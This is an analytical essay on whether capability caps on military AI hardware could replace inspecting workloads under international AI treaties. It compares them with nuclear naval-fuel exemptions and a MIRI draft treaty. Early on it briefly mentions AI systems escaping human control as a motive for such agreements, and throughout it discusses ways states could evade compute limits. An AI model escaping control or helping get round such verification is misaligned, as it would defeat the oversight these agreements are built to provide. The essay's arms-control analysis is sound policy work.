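# Hardware capability limits on military AI computing as a substitute for inspecting its workloads

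## The problem of exempting military computers from AI verification

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a single AI model, and would let inspectors check that states comply. Compliance is hard to check for armed forces and intelligence agencies, which own large computers and keep what they run on them secret. One possible answer is to supply them only with hardware that cannot train a frontier model (one that matches or beats the most capable of its day), and to let inspectors examine the hardware instead of the work done on it. This kind of limit, built into a chip or a group of chips, is called a capability cap, and no treaty uses one yet.

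### Why agreements would limit training compute

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the largest runs of that year at about 10^25 FLOP. They expect an agreement might restrict the FLOP in a run, the computing capacity of a data centre, or its networking. They worry about misuse, about systems that act against human interests and escape control, and about a race in which no country has time to develop safeguards.

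An agreement could in principle restrict data or algorithms, but people copy those easily. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains why computing hardware is easier to police: frontier training requires it, large installations are visible, inspectors can count chips, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. But hardware is still a proxy for capability. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of FLOP, and that reasoning models can gain abilities from longer inference without a new training run. Even a perfectly effective cap on training would therefore not freeze what a military can do with its existing models.

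As of late November 2026, no agreement that limits training compute is in force, but Washington and Beijing are discussing AI. China confirmed in May that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026), and in September they agreed on what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its aims, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes them, are modest. The two sides would swap methods for testing models before release and alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without announcing a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

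Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Neither government has publicly proposed an agreement to cap the capability of military AI hardware.

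### Accelerators, clusters and the traffic between them

An accelerator is a chip designed to do the arithmetic that AI models require. The best-known example, Nvidia's H100, can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. One H100-equivalent is a unit equal to that capacity. A cluster is a group of accelerators connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on one job.

Frontier training needs clusters. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed, a plausible rate for a large run, would take about 800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would take about a month if they could work as one machine.

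That proviso depends on the network. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different slice of the training data. Each slice produces a gradient, which is a list of corrections with one entry for every parameter. The groups then average their gradients before starting the next slice, since otherwise the copies would become different models. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, the gradient is 140 gigabytes, and the standard averaging procedure sends about twice that through each group's connection at every step. This takes under six seconds on a fast data-centre link of 50 gigabytes a second. On a link of one gigabit a second, which is 400 times slower, it takes 37 minutes, so averaging alone would take seven years over a run of 100,000 steps.

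Inference has no such step. The parameters no longer change, so the copies have nothing to average. Each copy answers requests on its own, and ten thousand copies can serve ten thousand users with hardly any traffic between them. But a large model does not fit on a single chip, so each copy is spread over several chips, which need fast links because they exchange intermediate results at every layer of the model. A designer who wants to permit inference and prevent training would therefore keep links fast within small groups of chips, called fixed sets, and slow between them.

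The seven-year figure assumes that the groups of chips synchronise at every training step. Low-communication training weakens that assumption because it lets the groups work separately and synchronise rarely. It is probably the strongest technical reason to doubt that slow links are an effective barrier.

### Secrecy, and what an exemption could hide

Workload inspection means checking what a computer is running, using code, logs or some cryptographic record of the computation. Hardware inspection means checking what it is physically able to run, based on the number and type of its chips and how the cables join them. Inspectors learn little about workloads by walking through the building, because a rack of accelerators looks the same whatever it is computing. Wasil and colleagues think data-centre visits could detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept some form of activity log.

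A defence ministry has reasons to refuse access to such logs. According to Daley, a rival could use the information a monitor might want to see (chip inventories, connections, utilisation, network traffic, the workload itself) to learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities support national-security work. The rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools. For an intelligence agency, disclosing the workload would be the most damaging, since it could reveal what the agency collects and about whom. Hardware inspection still reveals some of this information, particularly the inventories and bottlenecks, but not the content of the workload.

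Technology might eventually remove the dilemma. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty may have to cover those uses anyway. One scheme they describe combines special-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a mutually verified facility that runs checks without exposing the underlying data. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports wide disagreement about verification built into hardware between rival states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A defence ministry has little reason to risk its secrets on the optimistic estimates, and may agree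 to a treaty only if its computers are exempt.

The exempted defence pool is the set of accelerators whose workloads the agreement leaves uninspected. If the exemption has no conditions, this pool is the natural place for a prohibited training run. Nothing about an H100 marks it as military or civilian, and Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A government could classify a cluster, train the model there and copy the resulting file wherever it wanted. Satellites and power measurements would only show the other parties a large data centre they already knew about, and they would have agreed not to inspect its workloads.

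An earlier arms control treaty exempted the activity that was hardest to verify. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades.

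### What each cap would limit

The proposals rely mainly on three caps. The first, a cap on interconnect bandwidth, limits how fast chips or servers can exchange data. It is meant to make the averaging step in training so slow that thousands of chips cannot work as one machine, while each copy of a finished model still runs at full speed within its fixed set of chips.

A cap on cluster size limits how many accelerators can work together. A hundred H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP, again assuming they run at 40% of peak speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, has drafted a treaty with such a limit. In practice, a cap on cluster size is hard to separate from the bandwidth cap, because someone has to decide how slow a link must be before the machines at either end count as two clusters.

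The third cap sets a quota on the total operations a chip can perform, after which it stops or needs a new licence. This directly limits the computation available for a training run, and clever networking does not get around it. But inference also uses up the quota. A pool of 1,000 H100s running for a year at 40% of peak performs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the largest training runs of 2024. A quota small enough to rule out such a run would also stop that pool before the year was over, even if it had done only permitted work.

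Caps on memory, speed and precision play a supporting role. Standard training methods keep around 16 bytes in memory for every parameter, because they store the gradient and running averages alongside the parameter, while inference needs two bytes or fewer. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 1.1 terabytes for training and at most 140 gigabytes for inference. If chips had little memory, a training run would need more of them and depend more on the links between them, but it would also be harder to run large models or process long documents.

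A speed cap limits the FLOP/s of each chip. US export controls measure speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A state can still train models on slower chips by buying more of them, so a speed cap also needs a limit on the number of chips.

A precision cap would limit how many bits a chip can use to represent each number. Training makes many tiny corrections that are lost if the chip rounds too coarsely, whereas a finished model often runs acceptably on 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. A chip limited to low precision could in theory run models without being much use for training them. But developers already train large models partly in 8-bit arithmetic, so the difference in precision between training and running models, which the cap relies on, has been shrinking.

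### Four tests for a cap

Whether any of these caps could replace workload inspection comes down to four questions.

1. Does the cap block frontier training? It may be enough to make training very slow, but how slow depends on the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board puts the growth of frontier training compute at a doubling roughly every six months, and at that pace a covert run that takes four years is obsolete long before it ends. If the agreement has stopped everyone else, the same run could finish in front.
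2. Does it leave defence missions workable? A ministry that cannot do its job on capped chips will ask for uncapped ones as well, and the original problem returns. This question pulls against the first, since a tighter cap blocks more training and more legitimate work.
3. Can an inspector confirm it? The cap has to show in the hardware, without access to software or data, and it has to stay in place after the inspector leaves. That calls for tamper evidence, a feature that shows whether someone has opened or altered a device.
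4. Can the parties keep uncapped chips out? A hall full of capped accelerators is no reassurance if a second hall, which nobody declared, holds accelerators with no limit. Answering this means accounting for chips from the factory onward, well outside the military site.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that operators could fit to existing chips, and notes that these devices cannot verify what the chips are computing. That is a serious shortcoming for workload inspection, but close to ideal for a military host that wants to keep its workloads secret. Daley would object, however, that patterns in power use and availability also reveal information.

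### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties affect how easily a technology can be controlled, and their framework fits this problem fairly well. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating. Integration is how widely the technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. When it is high, each inspection risks exposing secrets unrelated to the agreement.

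Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 military technologies on how distinguishable they are and how widely they are used. Long-range ballistic missiles are distinguishable and have few other uses, and states have managed to limit them. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems are hard to distinguish and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspection to detect cheating but cannot accept what it would disclose. They find that states failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in it. Prospects are better for technologies with only one of these problems. Warships and aircraft are widely used but recognisable, so states could rely on national intelligence or on inspections with limited access. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but confined to a narrow sector, so states could tolerate intensive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe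 hold all other factors equal and do not claim that technology determines the outcome.

Daley places large AI clusters between the easy and the hard cases because they are conspicuous industrial installations, but one cluster can do permitted and secret work side by side. The accelerators themselves seem to belong in the dead zone, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread in the armed forces. A capability cap is meant to move them out of it by making the hardware easier to distinguish. Because a treaty of this kind bans frontier training by anyone, the inspector has to tell chips that can train a frontier model from chips that cannot, rather than military chips from civilian ones. If that difference is physical and visible, accelerators start to resemble warships. They are still just as widespread in the armed forces, so inspections still risk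 disclosing secrets, but the inspector needs to see much less.

Arms control has usually depended on physical differences that inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI systems offer nothing comparable to measure, which is probably true of a model's behaviour. Caps are appealing mainly because they limit physical quantities, such as the bandwidth of a link and the number of chips on it, but measuring these on a device whose owner may want to deceive the inspector is harder than counting.

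## Naval reactor fuel: a military exemption in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards already contain the kind of exemption a defence ministry might ask for. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The treaty forbids these states nuclear explosives but does not forbid other military uses of nuclear energy, most obviously submarine reactors. These reactors run on enriched uranium, sometimes weapons-grade, which stays for years inside vessels that navies do not want outsiders to examine.

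### What paragraph 14 exempts

The IAEA had to address this gap when it worked out how to verify the treaty. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, the agency's Director General gave the negotiating committee a note that already contained language on leaving material in non-peaceful activities outside safeguards. The committee turned that language into paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model for the agreement that each non-nuclear-weapon state signs with the agency.

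The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), applies safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. These safeguards rely mainly on accounting. The state keeps records of its uranium and plutonium, inspectors take their own measurements, and a shortfall may mean that material has gone into a weapon.

To withdraw material under paragraph 14, a state first informs the agency of the activity. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into nuclear weapons while exempt. The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use. Until then, the state must keep the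 agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports.

The agency must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". A navy therefore declares only the quantity and composition of the nuclear material it has withdrawn from safeguards. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to declare the number and type of accelerators in the exempted defence pool.

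Paragraph 14 does not specify how inspectors would check the declaration while the material is exempt, and nobody has had to settle this in practice. The model is more than fifty years old, but as of November 2026 no country had concluded an arrangement under the clause, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*. Australia and Brazil have been trying to conclude one for about five years.

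### Australia's sealed reactors

Under AUKUS, a pact announced in 2021, Britain and the United States are helping Australia replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons. Australia will first acquire complete submarines. It will later build its own around complete, welded power units, as the IAEA's report on the programme, *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), calls them. Each unit arrives with its fuel inside and needs no refuelling, so Australia would not have to handle the uranium during the submarine's working life. This makes the accounting much simpler, because inspectors would mainly need to know what came in, what eventually came out, and whether anyone had cut the weld in between.

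Britain and the United States both run their naval reactors on highly enriched uranium, as the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Eyes Shift in Naval Nuclear Fuel* notes, and the US fuel is weapon-grade. Unless the AUKUS partners develop a different core, Australia will receive uranium of about that grade. In a speech to the IAEA's board on behalf of the partners, Britain argued that the NPT permits transfers "at any enrichment level" if they are not for weapons and respect safeguards obligations (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). Paragraph 14 sets no limit on enrichment. Australia's arrangement would therefore contain the material securely without limiting its potential use in weapons.

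The negotiation was still open in June 2026, when the partners told the board that consultations were ongoing and that a further round had taken place in Australia that March (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). In late 2024 the two sides were discussing when the exemption would begin and end, and what the IAEA could verify before the fuel became exempt. Australia considers that the rest of its safeguards agreement continues to apply, and has offered additional verification measures. Inspectors have meanwhile visited relevant sites and collected environmental samples. Australia has a strong incentive to finish. An earlier statement by the mission explains that the AUKUS agreement, in force since January 2025, allows no nuclear material to reach Australia before an arrangement exists.

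Rauf (2026) complains that hardly anything is public about the technical side of the arrangement, apart from the three partners' early claims that they would define and interpret the exemption procedures themselves. China keeps putting the subject on the IAEA board's agenda. The partners reply that any state may negotiate safeguards with the IAEA in confidence, and that the finished arrangement will go to the board.

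### Brazil's reactor and South Korea's fuel

Brazil is probably the harder test, because it is developing its own reactor and will make the fuel in its own plants. The IAEA and ABACC, a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency, safeguard those plants. Article 13 of Brazil's safeguards agreement is its version of the exemption, and provides for "special procedures" when a state uses nuclear material for naval propulsion.

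Brazil proposed such procedures in May 2022, and the IAEA presented its own proposal later that year. The talks have since dealt largely with a prototype reactor on land, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a separate report on Brazil. Inspectors need to compare the building with its declared design, but parts of that design are secret. The IAEA, ABACC and Brazil therefore developed a verification procedure to protect the sensitive parts, and tested it at the prototype in September 2024. A capability cap would require something similar, since inspectors would have to confirm something about military hardware without learning everything about it.

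Brazil and the IAEA have disagreed over how much inspectors may see. Estadão's *Brasil não abre mão de sigilo de reator de submarino* reported in 2023 that the IAEA wanted to inspect the reactor as it would a civilian one. Brazil's navy accepted inspections but refused to expose data on what the submarine can do. In March 2026 the two sides had yet to reach a consensus, and Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026) described the same Brazilian fear that inspections would reveal sensitive details. There is not much hurry, because the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, according to Petrov's *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (2026).

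South Korea joined the states seeking this exemption in September 2026 and held its first technical consultation with the IAEA on 8 October. It plans to make its submarine fuel at home from imported uranium, and the United States has consented to an enrichment level below 20%, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that the parties have not settled who will supply the uranium. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide the material if the talks with the IAEA went badly.

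Of the three programmes, South Korea's most resembles the proposal for AI hardware. The military use stays secret and outside normal safeguards, but South Korea receives only material that cannot be used directly in a bomb. This limit comes from its deal with the United States and is not required by paragraph 14.

### Low-enriched fuel as a capability cap

Natural uranium contains about 0.72% uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily, and enrichment raises that share. Low-enriched uranium is below 20%. Today's US naval reactors use fuel enriched to 93–97%, according to a 2016 review by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence. A bomb made from uranium below 20% would be impractically large, but a reactor can run on low-enriched uranium because it needs only a slow, controlled chain reaction. A navy restricted to this fuel can therefore still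 power its submarines, and an inspector who knows the fuel's enrichment does not need to know where the submarines go.

Low-enriched fuel requires a larger core or earlier refueling unless engineers can pack the uranium more densely. Fuel enriched to 19.75% needs 4.7 times as much uranium as fuel enriched to 93% to hold the same amount of uranium-235. The US Navy's reactor office concluded in 2014 that low-enriched fuel "would negatively impact reactor endurance, reactor sizes, and ship costs", though it said an advanced fuel might reduce these effects. *Conceptual Research and Development Plan for Low-Enriched Uranium Naval Fuel* (2016), from NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and naval reactors, explains that warships need compact, quiet and long-lasting reactors and that highly enriched fuel has given the best performance.

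France runs its nuclear navy on low-enriched uranium anyway. Alain Tournyol du Clos, the lead architect of the French naval propulsion programme, has written a report on that choice. According to a notice of the report reposted by Kearney (2016) in *NEW REPORT*, France chose this fuel to save money in its defence budget. The US and French navies therefore both cite cost for opposite decisions. One reason may be that the United States has a large stock of highly enriched uranium originally produced for weapons, whereas a navy without one would have to pay for the enrichment.

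The 2016 American plan was to spend 15 years and about $1 billion developing a fuel enriched to 19.75%. The cost was about 5% of the reactor office's proposed budget, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *U.S. Office of Naval Reactors outlines $1 billion R&D plan* (2016). The JASON review the same year examined the new fuel concept, which fits more uranium into the same volume and so limits how much larger the reactor must be. The first submarine that could practically use the fuel would be the successor to the Virginia class, according to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the Navy would fix the design of that submarine's propulsion compartment by 2030 at the latest.

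The Arms Control Association's *The Feasibility of Ending HEU Fuel Use in the U.S. Navy* was more optimistic, estimating that the reactor office could begin producing low-enriched cores for all existing carriers and for newly designed submarines within about 20 years. The office was unenthusiastic. Its head, Admiral James Caldwell, told a Senate subcommittee in 2017 that "success would not be guaranteed" (Tabirian 2017, *NNSA Official Reaffirms Support for HEU in Naval Reactors*). A Federation of American Scientists task force had already concluded in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that the Navy had strong incentives to keep highly enriched fuel and might oppose a change that lacked full funding.

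The Navy seems to be right about the physics, but the drawbacks it describes are in size, endurance and cost, and the French fleet is evidence that a navy can operate with them. A defence ministry offered capped accelerators would probably also call them unworkable when they were only less capable or more expensive, so an agreement would need an independent way to check that claim. The ministry would at least have a chance to switch sooner than the Navy, since data centres replace their accelerators every few years and a submarine design lasts for decades.

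### Where the analogy with chips breaks down

Enrichment is a property of the material itself, so uranium at 19.75% has the same enrichment in a warehouse, a reactor or a laboratory. An instrument can measure it from the radiation the uranium gives off. Enrichment also does not depend on the amount of uranium. Without an enrichment plant, ten tonnes of low-enriched uranium bring a state no closer to a practical bomb than one tonne would.

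Accelerators can be pooled to increase their computing power. If twenty clusters of a hundred H100s could share work without losing efficiency, they could finish in about five months a run that would take one cluster eight years. How far this is possible over slow links is disputed, but because chips can be pooled, a chip's danger depends on its surroundings in a way that a fuel element's does not. An inspector would have to verify the chip, the links and the total number of chips in the pool, and someone would have to repeat these checks whenever the operator rearranged the data hall.

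A limit in FLOP also weakens as algorithms improve. The 20% limit on uranium enrichment means the same today as it did in 1972, because the amount of uranium-235 needed for a chain reaction depends on physical constants. If negotiators capped computation at one-eighth of what a dangerous model requires, and better algorithms halved that requirement every year, then after three years chips that complied with the cap would provide enough computation for such a model. The treaty would therefore need a procedure for tightening the cap, and a ministry that had already bought its hardware would have reason to resist each revision.

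Low-enriched uranium is less of a barrier than the gap between 20% and 93% suggests. By the standard formula, a plant that enriches natural uranium to 93% has done more than nine-tenths of the work by the time it reaches 19.75%. The cap holds mainly because the remaining step requires an enrichment plant, and inspectors watch those closely. The Arms Control Association's *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines* notes that if South Korea enriched its own submarine fuel, it could use the same technology to produce weapon-grade uranium. The strength of a cap on a chip likewise depends on what it takes to undo it. If that requires a new chip from a factory, the comparison is encouraging. If it requires only a cable or a software key, the cap is much weaker than low enrichment, and inspectors would have to rely on seals and enclosures.

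Probably the most important difference is that a chip can be misused without going missing. To make a bomb from submarine fuel, a state has to remove the fuel, and accountancy can detect the missing uranium when safeguards resume, although detection may come late and measuring the spent fuel could reveal how hard the navy had run the reactor. An accelerator that has trained a prohibited model is still in its rack, and the operator can present every chip for counting. The IAEA can perhaps tolerate weapon-grade uranium in a welded Australian reactor because diverted material would be missing from the inventory. An AI agreement that exempted uncapped accelerators would have no such check, so a physical limit matters more for chips than for naval fuel, even though it is harder to define.

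An AI agreement would also face different politics, because it would have to bind the armed forces of the United States and China from the start. Paragraph 14 applies to states that have given up nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China have not, and the NPT does not require them to put their naval fuel under safeguards. The American debate about low-enriched fuel was therefore about a limit that the Navy would adopt voluntarily. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a cap on an exempted military use under nuclear safeguards.

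## A draft treaty's cluster limit and its clause on sensitive sites

One draft treaty already contains most of the parts that an exemption for military computers would need. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt, for decades if necessary, progress towards AI far smarter than humans at every mental task. The draft leaves small clusters of accelerators unmonitored, allows limits on the links between chips, and permits gentler checks at sensitive sites. But it never combines these provisions into an exemption, and its commentary on armed forces rules one out.

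### From a limit on training to a limit on chips

The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A state that wants a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, give its staff access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Models that predate the agreement may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training, because many of them already exceed the main threshold and developers have published their parameters.

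These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. A hardware cap under this treaty would have to stop runs less than a tenth the size of any of those 30. Scher and colleagues chose a level they think is safe with the algorithms of 2025 and leaves some room for better algorithms, though they describe their numbers as best guesses.

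Inspectors cannot see the size of a training run from outside a building, but they can count chips, so the draft also limits hardware. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount 16 H100s carry. The memory limit is meant to hinder illicit training spread over several small clusters. Chips count as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. Two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers, with exactly 16 chips, are therefore not covered, but three in one building are, as is every supercomputer.

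A covered cluster must be in a declared facility and under monitoring. The figure of 16 comes largely from how long a cluster of that size would need to reach the training thresholds. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If it trains in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, the doubling and the halving cancel out, and 16 chips together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

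| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitored) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (prohibited) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |

Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. The earlier estimates for the H100 assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak. At that rate, 16 chips would need five years to reach the prohibited threshold. Two years is the safer figure for a treaty to use, since a government that meant to cheat would presumably hire people who can train models with 8-bit arithmetic.

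There are also practical reasons for a limit of around 16. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A much lower limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They still think the limit might have to drop to eight.

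Better algorithms would force the limit lower still. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit set at 16 H100s today would have to fall below one H100 after three years to allow no more capability than it does now. They propose restricting research as well, including work on better training methods, more efficient chips, and training across scattered hardware. A capped defence pool would need the same restrictions, and secret research is at least as hard to police as secret training. Scher and colleagues concede that states may be unable to gather intelligence on what their rivals do inside military facilities, and hope whistleblowers will fill some of the gap.

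### What a ministry could do with 16 chips

The draft already exempts some military computers, because it leaves any cluster below the limit unmonitored, whoever owns it. A defence ministry could put 16 H100s at each of a hundred bases without declaring any of them, as long as it kept the clusters separate, did not rotate chips between sites to defeat monitoring, and did no prohibited training.

Sixteen chips are enough to run a large model. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, well within the permitted memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites figures from Meta's report on the model, which suggest that 16 chips can process about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input a second and generate about 1,000. At 20 generated tokens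 a second for each user, that would serve about 50 people at once. An intelligence agency would find this slow, since processing a million intercepted messages of 500 tokens each would take more than a day. The agency would want many such sets of chips in one hall, which the draft would count as a single covered cluster.

Some secret training would also remain possible. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a run of 10^22 FLOP could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens. That is plenty for adapting an existing model to classified documents. For a larger run, the ministry would have to give the Technical Body supervised access to its training data and wait for both the Chinese and the American inspectors to approve the run. The draft lets the Technical Body make exceptions for safe applications, such as medical technology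 and self-driving vehicles, but it does not mention defence.

### Article VII

Article VII of the draft requires the operator of a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to accept continuous on-site verification of how it uses its chips. The Technical Body chooses the methods. It can station inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in the building, measure power, heat and network traffic, require mechanisms on the chips that could disable them remotely, or ask for a declaration of each workload and rerun the workload to check the declaration. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

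Paragraph 4 lets the Technical Body restrict how chips operate. To separate permitted inference from prohibited training, it may limit the bandwidth and delay between chips, the number or rate of their operations, and the speed at which they read their own memory. It may also restrict numerical precision to separate AI from other work. The precision cap described earlier would leave a chip only coarse arithmetic, but this restriction could instead remove fast low-precision arithmetic. Physical simulations generally need 64-bit numbers, so a machine built for them could probably still do its job.

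Paragraph 4 and the cluster limit together cover nearly every kind of capability cap, but Scher and colleagues intend the restrictions to aid monitoring. They explain in their commentary that, with 2025 algorithms, low-bandwidth cables would effectively limit chips to inference, but the commentary does not exempt those chips from inspection.

Under paragraph 5, the Technical Body would vary its methods according to how likely a cluster's owner is to use it for AI and how much the cluster matters to national security. A more sensitive facility might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security around their visits.

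In the commentary, Scher and colleagues write that militaries and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring" of their data centres, some of which may exceed 16 H100-equivalents while doing work unrelated to AI. They offer paragraph 5 as a compromise, but maintain that it would still be necessary to verify that these data centres are not doing dangerous AI work. The members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would work with the agencies to get the Technical Body the information it needs while protecting the agencies' secrets. A ministry could therefore negotiate how inspectors verify its computers, but it could not exempt a pool of them from verification.

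Paragraph 5 also relaxes the part of inspection that a capability cap depends on. To confirm that a hall contains only small groups of chips with slow links between them, an inspector has to walk in, count the chips and follow the cables. The draft would give foreign inspectors less of that access at sensitive sites and rely more on automated methods, some of which record what the chips are doing. A clause for capped hardware would have to let inspectors into the building but keep them from seeing the workload.

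A ministry can avoid some of the difficulty by keeping its accelerators apart from its other computers. The draft asks states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated hardware, because mixed facilities make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues accept that this separation may not be worth the inconvenience. It would also benefit the ministry, because inspectors could examine the accelerators without going near the machines that handle personnel records or signals, and those machines would keep running if the ministry had to switch the accelerators off.

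### Excluding a computer because it cannot train

Scher's earlier report with Thiergart offers more support for dropping workload inspection altogether at a capped site. They assume that governments will spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement, and look for measures that would multiply the cost of a violation by a hundred or more. In their two-stage procedure, inspectors first exclude computers that cannot support a large training run, then check what the rest are being used for. They introduce the first stage mainly to save effort and to spare people with a personal computer from inspection, but the same reasoning could apply to a military site.

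The operator of a data centre could claim either that its chips were busy with some other, permitted job, or that they could not have taken part in a large training run at all. Only the second claim lets the operator keep its work secret, because the first requires a record of the job and some way to check it. The second is also easier to defend. Developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so chips perform more operations than the job strictly requires, and a cheating operator could pass off other work as these extra operations. If the chips are physically incapable of joining a large run, nobody has to audit the extra operations.

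It is difficult to establish from a chip count that a cluster can't be used to train models. Scher and Thiergart worry that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could share a training run, and doubt that inspectors could safely ignore even clusters of a few hundred. Chip type is not much easier to rely on for now, because engineers could probably adapt some existing inference chips to train models. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips truly unfit for training are one to four years away.

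Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about slow links. Their example uses fixed sets of 128 chips. To train Llama 3.1 405B in the ordinary way, each set would have to send and receive about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A set that only runs the model sends and receives only text, which needs 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less. They then suppose that low-communication training cuts the training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13 megabytes a second. A limit of one megabit a second would still slow such a run about a hundredfold, while leaving enough bandwidth for text.

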